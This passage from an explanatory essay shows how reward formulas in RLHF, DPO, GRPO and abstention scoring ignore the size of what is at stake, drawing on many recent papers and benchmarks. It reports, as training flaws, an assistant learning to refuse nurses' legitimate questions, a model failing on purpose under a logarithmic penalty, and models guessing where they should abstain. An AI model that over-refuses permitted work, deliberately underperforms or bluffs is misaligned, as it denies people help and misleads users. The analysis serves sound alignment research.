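$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

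The difference in reward between two answers is the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. It grows as more raters agree, and a rater who barely cares affects it as much as one whose health depends on the answer.

Suppose 70 raters each gain 1 from answer A compared with answer B, and 30 each lose 5. A gets 70% of the vote, so its reward is higher than B's by ln(70/30), or about 0.85, although choosing A leaves the group worse off by 80 in total. The reward gap would still be 0.85 if the 30 each lost 500.

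If A is a refusal, the 70 might be people who would rather not read about drug overdoses, and the 30 might be nurses who need a straight answer. The assistant learns to refuse, and its false positives are the nurses' questions, which it should have answered. This target puts the errors on people who have a lot at stake but are outnumbered.

The gaps in reward are also misleading when training weighs one prompt against another. Suppose that 99% of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, while raters split 60 to 40 between two answers about a serious illness. The gap is about 4.6 for the spelling mistake and about 0.41 for the illness. Training adds up rewards across prompts as if they were amounts of the same thing. If a change to the assistant corrected one spelling mistake and gave ten people the worse answer about their illness, the total reward would rise by about 0.5.

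Training involves trade-offs between prompts. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked the loss on 100 test comparisons during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that uses the same formula to train the assistant on the pairs without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the comparisons the loss was higher at the end than at the start.

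The size of a preference matters most when the outcome is uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that must choose between a mediocre but safe action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Suppose an assistant can answer a medical question cautiously or confidently, and the confident answer is right 95% of the time and dangerous otherwise. If 90% of raters prefer the correct confident answer to the cautious one, its reward is 2.2 higher. If 99% prefer the cautious answer to the dangerous one, the dangerous answer's reward is 4.6 lower. On average, the confident answer is ahead by about 1.9, so training favours it.

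More agreement among the raters would hardly help. The dangerous answer would have to score about 42 lower for the danger to outweigh the benefit, which corresponds to roughly one dissenting vote in a quintillion. The one user in twenty who gets the dangerous answer bears the harm.

Votes would measure the strength of a preference if one person compared the same two answers many times and chose more consistently when the difference mattered more. The log-odds of those choices would then reflect how much the difference mattered. But Whitfill and Slocum point out that preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of each pair. They add that consistency is a poor guide to importance, because almost everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over one with it, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice.

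### What votes leave out

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather read about other things than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but some poorer students may never find out how they could afford college.

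If 80% of customers prefer to leave the grant out, the reward gap is 1.39 in favour of leaving it out, whatever the other 20% stand to lose. The votes would be the same if the poorer students had a hundred times as much at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by their average value to users from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

They also show that the rewards usually put the answers in the right order if the differences between raters are random noise with the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because the grant matters enormously to one group and hardly at all to the other.

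When there are more than two answers, one set of rewards has to fit all the votes, and the log-odds formula no longer holds exactly for each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters see every pair equally often, the rewards rank the answers by *Borda count*, which is each answer's average share of the vote against the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this rule can reject an answer that would beat each of the others head to head.

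For example, suppose that 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so its average share is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B has the highest reward. Here the Borda count reflects something like strength of preference, since 40 people put A last, but only because C was in the data. If the raters had compared only A and B, A would have won.

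Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much value a training method can lose in this way. They give each user a value between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume that each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in value multiplied by a number *β*. A higher *β* means more consistent choices. The *distortion* of a method is the average value of the best possible answer divided by the average value of the answer the method picks, in the worst case. They show that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

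$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

When *β* is 5, this is about 2.5. The proof uses a small group with strong preferences and a large group with weak ones. Suppose that just under 20% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The smaller group almost always votes for A. The larger group votes against it only 62% of the time, because its members barely care. A therefore ties exactly with each of the other answers, which also tie with one another. Nothing in the data distinguishes A from the others, although its average value is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

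Standard RLHF can do considerably worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion can grow exponentially with *β* once the developer restricts how far the assistant may move from its earlier behaviour. In their example, raters mostly compare two answers with a popular third one and seldom with each other, so the reward model ranks those two badly. The restriction then keeps the assistant away from the popular answer and leaves it to choose between the other two. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, uses no rewards and looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote. Its guarantee is the best possible, but still allows for the loss in the example with the tied votes.

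In a newer proposal, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one system that can respond differently to different groups, including overlapping ones. They prove that the same limit on distortion then applies within every group. They tested the system on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

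If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, distortion within the group can fall almost to 1, meaning almost no loss. A chatbot given students' family incomes could mention the Pell Grant to those who need it. But the developer has to name the groups in advance, and the method doesn't help people the assistant can't place in a group, such as a nurse whose account looks like everyone else's.

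### Asking what a better answer is worth

Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers collect the wrong kind of data. Choices are *ordinal* feedback, which gives only an order, while *cardinal* feedback also gives the size of each difference. They prove that no method using only ordinal feedback can always find the model a developer would most prefer.

Their proof needs just two models and two prompts, with each model better on one of the prompts. Two developers who agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but disagree about which prompt matters more, would give identical ordinal feedback. A training method would have to choose the same model for both, so one developer would get the model they consider worse.

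Their remedy, which comes from economics, is to ask labellers how much they would pay to have the better answer instead of the worse one. Five labellers did this for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, with no money changing hands, and reported that it took about 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer. The researchers then adapted DPO to fit the stated amounts by squared error, so the system learns the average amount, as in the earlier discussion of tax errors.

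In the first test, each labeller judged two very simple "models" that differed on only three prompts, so it was possible to ask which model was better overall. Training on amounts favoured the better model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and the amounts led to an acceptable choice in 92% of these, compared with 33% for choices alone. (Both methods could be right if the labeller had no preference between the models.)

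In a second test, an existing reward model replaced the human labellers. Training on the strength of its preferences produced a 50% higher average reward than training on its choices. These strength ratings contain no human error, so the result shows what perfect ratings could achieve.

The third test trained a chatbot on the real labels:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
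| Preferred answer, all comparisons equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred answer, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred answer where the difference was one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred answer where the difference was one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The two systems were right about equally often, but the one trained on amounts made more of its mistakes on style and fewer on substance. This resembles the tax audits, where predicting amounts also shifted errors from one kind of case to another. The gains are small, and both chatbots did badly on the difficult prompts.

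### Adding strength to the training

Some developers were already asking raters how strongly they preferred an answer. Meta did this for Llama 2, a language model released in 2023, and used the replies to set a *margin* *m* in the training loss:

$$-\ln\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m).$$

A stronger preference gets a larger margin, so training pushes the rewards for the two answers further apart. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that this helped the Llama 2 reward model judge helpfulness more accurately, especially when one answer was clearly better.

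Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, propose multiplying the ordinary loss by *m* instead. A preference of strength 3 then counts like three votes. The difference between the two methods is considerable in the earlier example, in which 70 people gain 1 from answer A and 30 lose 5. Suppose that every rater reports their stake accurately and training uses each report separately:

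| What the model learns from | Reward of A minus reward of B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| Votes alone | 0.85 | A |
| Votes with a margin | 1.29 | A |
| Votes weighted by strength | −0.76 | B |
| Average of the stated effects | −0.80 | B |

The margin makes the problem slightly worse. A large margin can bring a vote's pull on the reward gap close to its upper limit but not past it, so the 30 people can't outweigh the 70, however much they stand to lose.

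Weighting the votes gives the right order because the gap becomes ln(70/150), the log-odds of the stakes on each side. But the gap doesn't measure the total effect, since it would be the same if everyone's stake were a thousand times larger. Only the average of the stated effects would reflect that increase.

Wang and colleagues had raters score each answer separately and also compare the two answers on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". This allowed them to test ratings and preferences on the same material. The table shows scores on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers:

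| Training method | From scratch | Starting from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |
| Preferences, no strength | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Preferences with a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Preferences weighted by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Ratings and weighted preferences did about equally well, and combining them worked best. But RewardBench doesn't weight its questions by how much they matter, so it can't show whether the rewards measure importance. When the team used the same preferences to train assistants with DPO, the three versions scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, well within the margin of error.

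When the team prepared the data, it also removed the ratings of many of the people this section is about. For each pair, it kept the three most similar ratings and averaged them. It discarded the pair if those three were too far apart or averaged about zero. Suppose that three of five raters find one answer slightly better (+1 each) and two find the other much better (−3 each). The team would keep the three mild ratings and label the pair +1, although all five add up to −3. This cleaning raised a standard measure of rater agreement from 0.49 to 0.88. It removes careless ratings, but it also removes those of a minority with strong and genuine reasons to disagree.

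More recently, researchers have tried to get preference strength from better sources. Kaufmann and colleagues rank each rater's comparisons from strongest preference to weakest and train the reward model to reproduce that ranking. On a newer version of RewardBench, using raters' stated preference strength improved the score by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance, while using agreement among four raters improved it by 3.0 points. Agreement makes votes easier to predict, so the larger gain isn't evidence that the reward model learned what matters more.

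Chittepu and colleagues suggest showing a rater two preferences and asking which is stronger, so that the rater doesn't have to give a number. They tried this on 5,000 preferences with GPT-4.1 as the rater. The resulting assistant beat one trained with ordinary DPO 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for an assistant whose margins came from numerical scores.

They also found a conflict between predicting preferences accurately and producing good answers. In an earlier test, one version of their method predicted 80% of preferences correctly, while another predicted only 71% but produced better answers. The more accurate version got more of the weak preferences right and fewer of the strong ones. A developer who chose it for its accuracy would treat a trivial mistake and a serious one as equally bad.

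People also vote more consistently on some prompts than on others. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that only the difference in reward divided by the noise can be inferred from votes. A 60 to 40 split could come from a small difference in reward on a clear question or a large one on a confusing question. They therefore estimate a noise level for each prompt and combine it with margins based on the stated strength of preference.

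On 800 test prompts, margins alone beat ordinary DPO 54.8% of the time. Also adjusting for answer length raised this to 56.6%, and adding the noise estimate raised it to 65.3%. A method that adjusts for length but uses no strength ratings reached 58.9%, so most of the improvement probably didn't come from the ratings. The judge in these tests was another reward model, whose scores may also reflect agreement more than importance.

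Other researchers change what the reward model predicts. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats judgments such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" as ordered categories, so no one has to decide in advance how many points each is worth. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that predicts a distribution of ratings for each answer. If some raters love an answer and others hate it, the distribution can have two peaks, whereas a single reward would place the answer somewhere in the middle.

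Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a related idea on data from Anthropic, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets gave the unsafe answer a higher reward for 25% of prompts designed to get around an assistant's safety training. The researchers then trained a model to predict a distribution of rewards for each answer and scored the answer by the bottom 1%. The unsafe answer scored higher for 13% of the prompts, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 68% to 66%. Judging answers by their lowest predicted rewards better protects people whom an answer would hurt badly, but it also gives a small group a near-veto.

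### The case against strength ratings

The usual objection is that people can't put reliable numbers on their preferences. The raters in the data from Wang and colleagues had just a few options, yet their raw agreement was only moderate, at 0.49. Chittepu and colleagues cite evidence that two people who agree on which answer is better may still give inconsistent scores.

Whitfill and Slocum reply that strength ratings can be noisy and still contain more information than votes. A model trained on stated amounts predicted new amounts with 56% lower squared error than a model trained on choices. Their reply is fair for comparisons between prompts, where errors in many ratings can cancel out, but it is less reassuring for a rare, very serious case that only a few raters have seen.

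Exaggeration is harder to deal with because it doesn't cancel out. If 99 people each gain 1 from an answer and one person falsely claims to lose 100, the average becomes negative. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes an evaluator who thinks an answer deserves a 3 but expects the average to be 5, and who can pull the average down to 4 by giving a score below 3. A developer could use the median instead, which nobody can move closer to their own view by lying. But the median effect of answer A in the earlier example is a gain of 1, so the developer would again ignore the 30 people who lose 5.

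Votes can be manipulated too. The same paper notes that every reasonable voting rule sometimes gives people a reason to misreport what they want, and Siththaranjan and colleagues make the same point about the Borda count. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out a weaker standard that lets raters gain from misreporting, but only up to a limit.

A simple way to limit exaggeration is to cap how strong a preference anyone can claim. If each supporter of an answer gains 1 and nobody can claim to lose more than 5, opponents must make up more than a sixth of the raters to turn the average against it. With a cap of 3, they must make up more than a quarter. A lower cap protects better against exaggeration but gives less protection to people whose losses really are large. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying fixed budgets, which would force raters to claim weaker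 preferences on some answers if they claimed stronger ones on others.

Some people would prefer votes even if everyone were honest, because voting gives each person the same influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Suppose that 95% of users benefit slightly from accurate information about vaccines, and 5% sincerely find it intolerable. If the average distress per person in the second group is more than 19 times the average benefit per person in the first, an assistant trained on average effects will withhold the information from everyone.

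Finally, the same dollar amount may mean different things to different people, as with thefts from rich and poor people. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of that labeller's answers. This stops a wealthy labeller from having more influence just by naming larger sums. But it also treats someone who values three improvements at $1, $2 and $6 the same as someone who values them at $10, $20 and $60, even if the second person has ten times as much at stake.

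Kaufmann and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing strength of preference only within one rater's answers, which also leaves differences between raters out of the ranking. Whitfill and Slocum say they are trying to satisfy a single developer rather than combine many people's wishes. Their method can help that developer give a medical error more weight than a matter of style. It doesn't settle whether the 30 people who lose 5 should outweigh the 70 who gain 1, because different people's ratings can be compared only if the developer decides how.

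## Reinforcement learning on pass or fail and on the size of the result

Many tasks that AI systems learn need no human votes, because a program can check the result, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the correct one or by running tests on code. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result. Developers often set it at 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This makes the reward a probability target, because its average is the share of attempts that succeed.

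This kind of training doesn't flag anyone, so its errors are the failures that remain afterward. They fall on users whose tasks were neglected in training, or on third parties harmed when a task fails.

### Counting failures or adding up losses

Suppose two AI agents each attempt 100 tasks. The first fails five tasks worth $10,000 each, so it scores 95% and loses $50,000. The second fails ten tasks worth $10 each, so it scores 90% and loses $100. A pass-or-fail reward favours the first agent.

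The reward also affects which tasks improve. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 invoices worth $10 each and ten contracts worth $10,000 each. It gets 80% of the invoices and 50% of the contracts right. The developer has time to raise one of these success rates to 90%.

| | Tasks failed | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| No more training | 205 | $52,000 |
| More training on invoices | 105 | $51,000 |
| More training on contracts | 201 | $12,000 |

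A developer who counts successes will choose the invoices, and five contract clients will still get bad work. If the developer adds up dollars instead, they will choose the contracts, leaving 200 invoice customers with bad work. The choice wouldn't matter if the agent could learn to do both kinds of work perfectly.

Developers usually train on all the tasks together, and the size of the rewards determines how much each task influences the trained model. Several common training methods remove differences in reward size, sometimes without the developer intending it.

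### Reward clipping in Atari games

An early example is DQN, an agent that learned to play many Atari video games in 2015. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. DQN's developers clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1 so that they could use the same settings for every game. Eating a ghost then earned the agent no more than eating a small pellet. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains that clipping makes an agent maximise how often it scores instead of its total score.

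Without clipping, the typical size of a training update varied by a factor of more than a million between games, so no single setting suited them all. Pop-Art addresses this by tracking the average and spread of the values the agent is learning to predict and rescaling them to a standard size. It applies the same scale to everything in a game, so eating a ghost still counts for more than eating a pellet.

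The agent with Pop-Art learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher than the clipped agent. In Time Pilot, the clipped agent scored more in the long run by shooting at anything that moved, while the Pop-Art agent went straight for the mothership, which is worth many points but ends the level. Both agents considered only the next dozen or so seconds, so pursuing a large immediate reward could lead to a lower total.

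The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped agent in 32 of 57 games, and the median difference in score was 0.4%. Clipping therefore hurt scores less than the example of the ghosts would lead one to expect. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that many Atari games happen to be designed in a way that suits collecting many rewards regardless of their size.

Rescaling mattered much more when one agent had to learn all 57 games. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), such an agent trained on unclipped rewards reached a median of 101% of human performance with rescaling and close to 0% without it. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that many later Atari agents instead compressed large values, much as a logarithm does. Ordinary methods are still sensitive to scale. When *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*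 (2026) multiplied the rewards in a simple game by 1,000, a standard learner's score fell from 0.99 to almost zero, and Pop-Art restored it.

Rescaling each game separately also makes the games count about equally, however many points they offer. This makes sense for video games, because a point in Pong can't be compared with a point in Ms. Pac-Man, but it makes less sense for invoices and contracts, which are both valued in dollars.

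### How GRPO cancels the stake

Developers often train language models to reason with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and a checker gives each answer a reward *R*. GRPO then calculates each answer's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

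Here *μ* is the average reward in the group of answers and *σ* is the standard deviation. Suppose that the developer multiplies every reward for a task by its stake *v*. The average becomes *vμ* and the standard deviation becomes *vσ*, so

$$\frac{vR_i - v\mu}{v\sigma} = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The stake cancels out. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work with images, gives the same proof and adds that shifting all the rewards by a constant makes no difference either.

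For example, if two of eight answers are right and a right answer gets a reward of 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If a right answer gets 10,000 instead, the average is 2,500 and the standard deviation is about 4,330, but the advantages are the same. A developer could therefore put a dollar value on every task and get exactly the same model.

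The simplest remedy is to leave out the division. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* to fix a different problem. The division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Without the division, a right answer in the example has an advantage of 7.5 on a $10 task and 7,500 on a $10,000 task.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes what each version maximises when groups are large and rewards are pass or fail. If *p* is the model's success rate on a task, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √*p* over all tasks, and the version without the division maximises the average of *p*. If the developer multiplies each task's rewards by its stakes, *v*, GRPO's objective stays the same, but the version without the division maximises the average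 of *vp*, the expected value of the completed work.

With the division, a small improvement in *p* has a weight of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

This is about 4.6 for a task with a 5% success rate and 2 for one with a 50% success rate. Raising the success rate by one percentage point on a $10 task at 5% therefore counts 2.3 times as much as doing so on a $10,000 task at 50%. Without the division, and with the stakes included in the rewards, the improvement on the $10,000 task counts 1,000 times as much as the one on the $10 task.

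The division does help with hard tasks. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 very simple tasks, and the hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. A developer can keep the division and multiply the advantage by the stake afterwards, which is the same as weighting the task's loss. *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) similarly weights its penalty for long answers after the division, because the weight had no effect when it was applied to the reward beforehand. Sampling high-stakes tasks more often would also work.

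In driving, dividing by the standard deviation can hide dangerous mistakes. Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) trained a system called Plan-R1 to choose a car's path, with rewards for safety, comfort, progress and obeying speed limits. In nearly 80% of the groups, none of the sampled paths broke a safety rule, so the rewards differed mostly in things like comfort. Suppose half the paths in one group score 1 and the other half crash and score 0. In another group, half score 0.82 and the rest score 0.80 because of slightly rougher braking. GRPO gives advantages of +1 and −1 in both groups. Tang and colleagues instead divided by the same constant for every group, so the crash would count 50 times as much as the braking. They report that Plan-R1 was considerably safer than earlier planners on a standard driving test. But any collision sets the reward to zero, so a scrape and a fatal crash still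 count the same.

The division can also magnify differences that hardly matter. In an example from *ViRA*, 12 answers are all correct, but one of them has a slightly lower reward. That answer gets an advantage of −3.32, however small the difference, while a wrong answer in a group that is half right gets −1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a related problem in which every attempt at a task fails and a small bonus for something else dominates the training. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division can improve the answers when rewards are noisy scores from a reward model.

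None of these changes helps if the model never fails during training. Even if it fails a task 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight answers will contain only successes. Every advantage in those groups is zero, and stays zero when multiplied by the cost of a failure, whether that is $1 or $1 million. The developer needs larger groups, or tests designed to provoke the failure.

Some methods deliberately reweight tasks by difficulty instead of stake. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) studies training that maximises the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It shows that this is equivalent to ordinary training with a task's rewards multiplied by *k*(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*−1</sup>, where *p* is the success rate after training. With four attempts, the multiplier is about 2.9 for a task with a 10% success rate and 0.004 for one with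 a 90% success rate. This suits a programmer who can run four attempts and keep the one that works. But a customer may get only one attempt at a $10,000 task with a 90% success rate, and the training gives almost no weight to reducing the remaining 10% chance of failure.

### Rewarding correct answers by their exam points

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Every Question Has Its Own Value*, tested rewards based on stakes directly. They trained language models on 100,000 questions, mostly from Chinese exams, and gave bigger rewards for questions worth more points. If *v* is a question's share of the total points in its exam, a correct answer earned

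$$1+\min(10v,\,1).$$

A question worth 2% of the exam therefore earned a reward of 1.2, and one worth 10% earned 2. Questions worth more points still earned larger rewards, but a fivefold difference in points became a 1.7-fold difference in reward.

They compared this with a reward of 1 for every correct answer, using three training methods and two sizes of model. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 71.5%, and their share of points won from 59.5% to 62.3%. For the smaller models, average accuracy rose from 65.1% to 66.0%, and the share of points from 55.9% to 57.9%. The answers were also less than half as long on average.

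The researchers ran further comparisons with one of the training methods and the smaller model:

| Reward for a correct answer | Accuracy | Share of points won |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 65.9% | 56.7% |
| Always about 1.2 | 65.3% | 55.1% |
| Based on another question's points, chosen at random | 66.4% | 57.4% |
| Based on the question's own points | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Based on its own points, without the cap of 2 | 66.4% | 57.6% |

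Raising every reward by the same 20% should make little difference, yet the share of points fell by 1.6 percentage points. Some of the 2.2-point gain from using the right values could therefore be due to chance. But the share of points rose in all six of the main comparisons, which is harder to explain by chance.

The gains were smallest with GRPO, at 1.7 and 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2.0 to 4.3 for the other methods. We would expect this if the division removed part of the signal, but Yu and colleagues don't say whether their version of GRPO includes the division. If it does, the points should have cancelled completely, and the gain must have another cause.

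Accuracy on the least valuable fifth of the questions rose in five of the six comparisons and fell by 0.2 points in the other. The rewards differ by a factor of two at most, so low-value questions still carry substantial weight in training. The same result might not hold if rewards were in full dollars, because a $10,000 task would have 1,000 times the weight of a $10 task.

### The cost of a wrong answer

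A pass-or-fail reward also gives a wrong answer the same zero as no answer. A model therefore does at least as well by guessing as by answering "I don't know", even if the guess has only a 1% chance of being right. If the guess is wrong, the user who relies on it bears the consequences.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

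$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

so it is worthwhile only when *p* is above *t*. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs a penalty of 3 and 90% needs a penalty of 9. (The paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, but a penalty of 2 produces a threshold of about 67%.) *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule, in which a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*.

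The penalty is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. If a correct drug dose is worth $20 to a user and a wrong one does $180 of harm, the penalty is 9 and the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. If a good film recommendation is worth $20 and a bad one wastes $5 of the user's time, the model should answer when it is at least 20% sure. As with flags, a single threshold can't suit both. A high threshold also harms some users, because someone whose question the model has an 85% chance of answering correctly gets no answer at a threshold of 90%.

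*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured the confidence threshold that Google's Gemma 27B uses when nobody specifies one. The model was about as likely to answer as to abstain at a confidence of 38.6%. That corresponds to a penalty of about 0.63, as if a wrong answer did less harm than a right answer did good. When given a threshold, Gemma followed it only approximately and abstained somewhat too often.

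Another approach is to train the model to report how confident it is. Damani and colleagues do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and its reward is

$$c-(q-c)^2,$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right with probability *p* earns the most on average by reporting *q* = *p*, which gives it an expected reward of *p*². That rises with *p*, so the model still benefits from choosing the answer most likely to be right.

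*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence but has no upper limit, which gives the model a reason to fail on purpose. With the usual logarithmic loss, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns about −0.31 on average, even with an honest *q*. An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model reports no confidence in it. The model therefore scores higher by failing on purpose unless its chance of being right is above about 65%. In a small test by Damani and colleagues, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, and had perfect calibration and 0% accuracy. The model trained with the squared penalty was right 34.4% of the time.

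A reliable confidence score lets users take their own stakes into account, as an office can when it estimates probability and size separately. But it gives the model no information about which questions are worth getting right. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) suggests that the organisation using a model set a price for each error, equal to the smallest payment that would make up for it, and a separate price for each refusal to answer. If an error costs $100 and a refusal costs $10, the model should answer when its confidence is above 90%. Like a bank's fraud costs, these prices include harm to customers only if the organisation counts it.

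### Tasks passed and dollars earned

SWE-Lancer, a test from OpenAI, reports both the share of tasks a model passes and the dollars it would have earned. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it contains more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, for which clients paid over $1 million in total. The programming jobs range from $50 bug fixes to one that paid $32,000. In early 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the programming tasks and 44.9% of the management tasks, in which it had to choose the best proposal. It would have earned about $403,000, roughly 40% of the total. Those scores are far out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but they show that the pass rate and the earnings are separate results.

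Earnings are a better guide than the pass rate to how much paid work a model can do, but the fee for a job doesn't measure the harm a failure could cause. A client might pay $50 to fix a login page, but a bad fix could expose the details of thousands of customers. The fee also depends on how long the job takes. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of long office tasks, lists an estimated market price for each task and the time a junior worker needs to complete it. Both figures help estimate the labour an AI system could save, but neither measures the harm done if the work is wrong and nobody notices.

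### A limit on the chance of harm or on expected harm

So far, a large enough benefit could always outweigh a possible loss. A developer can instead set a limit that an agent mustn't exceed, whatever the benefit. The limit can apply to the chance of harm or to the expected amount:

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss | 1% | 10% |
| Size of the loss | $100,000 | $500 |
| Expected loss | $1,000 | $50 |
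| Limit of 5% on the chance | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Limit of $100 on the expected loss | Forbidden | Allowed |

The limit on chance protects people from frequent small losses but exposes them to rare large ones, while the limit on expected loss does the reverse. Using both limits would forbid both actions and might leave the agent unable to do much.

Both limits allow actions that have a tiny chance of an extreme loss. A one in a million chance of losing $50 million passes both, because the probability is below 5% and the expected loss is only $50. Risk also adds up over repeated actions. An agent that takes 100 independent actions like A has a 63% chance of causing at least one $100,000 loss, even though each action is within the 5% limit.

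*Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025) describes a robot that measures risk purely as the probability of hitting someone. It combines the separate probabilities for everyone nearby. If three pedestrians each have a 2% chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision is about 5.9%, which would exceed a 5% limit. But the measure doesn't distinguish between brushing someone's sleeve and knocking them over.

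### Who bears the risk on the road

A self-driving car can put different people at risk depending on whether it plans by collision probability or by expected injury. Suppose a car can pass close to a cyclist, with a 2% chance of a collision, or close to a lorry, with a 5% chance. Hitting the cyclist would seriously injure the cyclist 40% of the time, and hitting the lorry would seriously injure the car's passenger 4% of the time. A car that minimises the chance of a collision passes close to the cyclist. One that minimises the chance of serious injury passes close to the lorry, because that risk is 0.2% instead of 0.8%. This second choice would lead to more collisions and shift the risk of serious injury from the cyclist to the passenger.

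In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) built a planner that multiplies the probability of each collision by the estimated harm. The harm estimate depends partly on how suddenly each party's speed would change, which depends on their masses. In a crash between a 1,500 kg car and a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist undergoes about 94% of their combined change in speed.

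The planner chooses a path based on the average risk to everyone, how unequally the risk is spread, and the worst harm that could happen to anyone, regardless of its probability. It can exceed a set limit on expected harm only if no other path is available. For example, the car will stay behind a group of cyclists if overtaking would be too risky.

The researchers ran the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenes alongside a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the risk to the car, and a standard planner that ignored risk. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, those for pedestrians and cyclists were considerably lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the car's own risk was only slightly higher. In the simulated accidents, total harm to other road users was similar under these two planners, but there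 were few accidents to compare.

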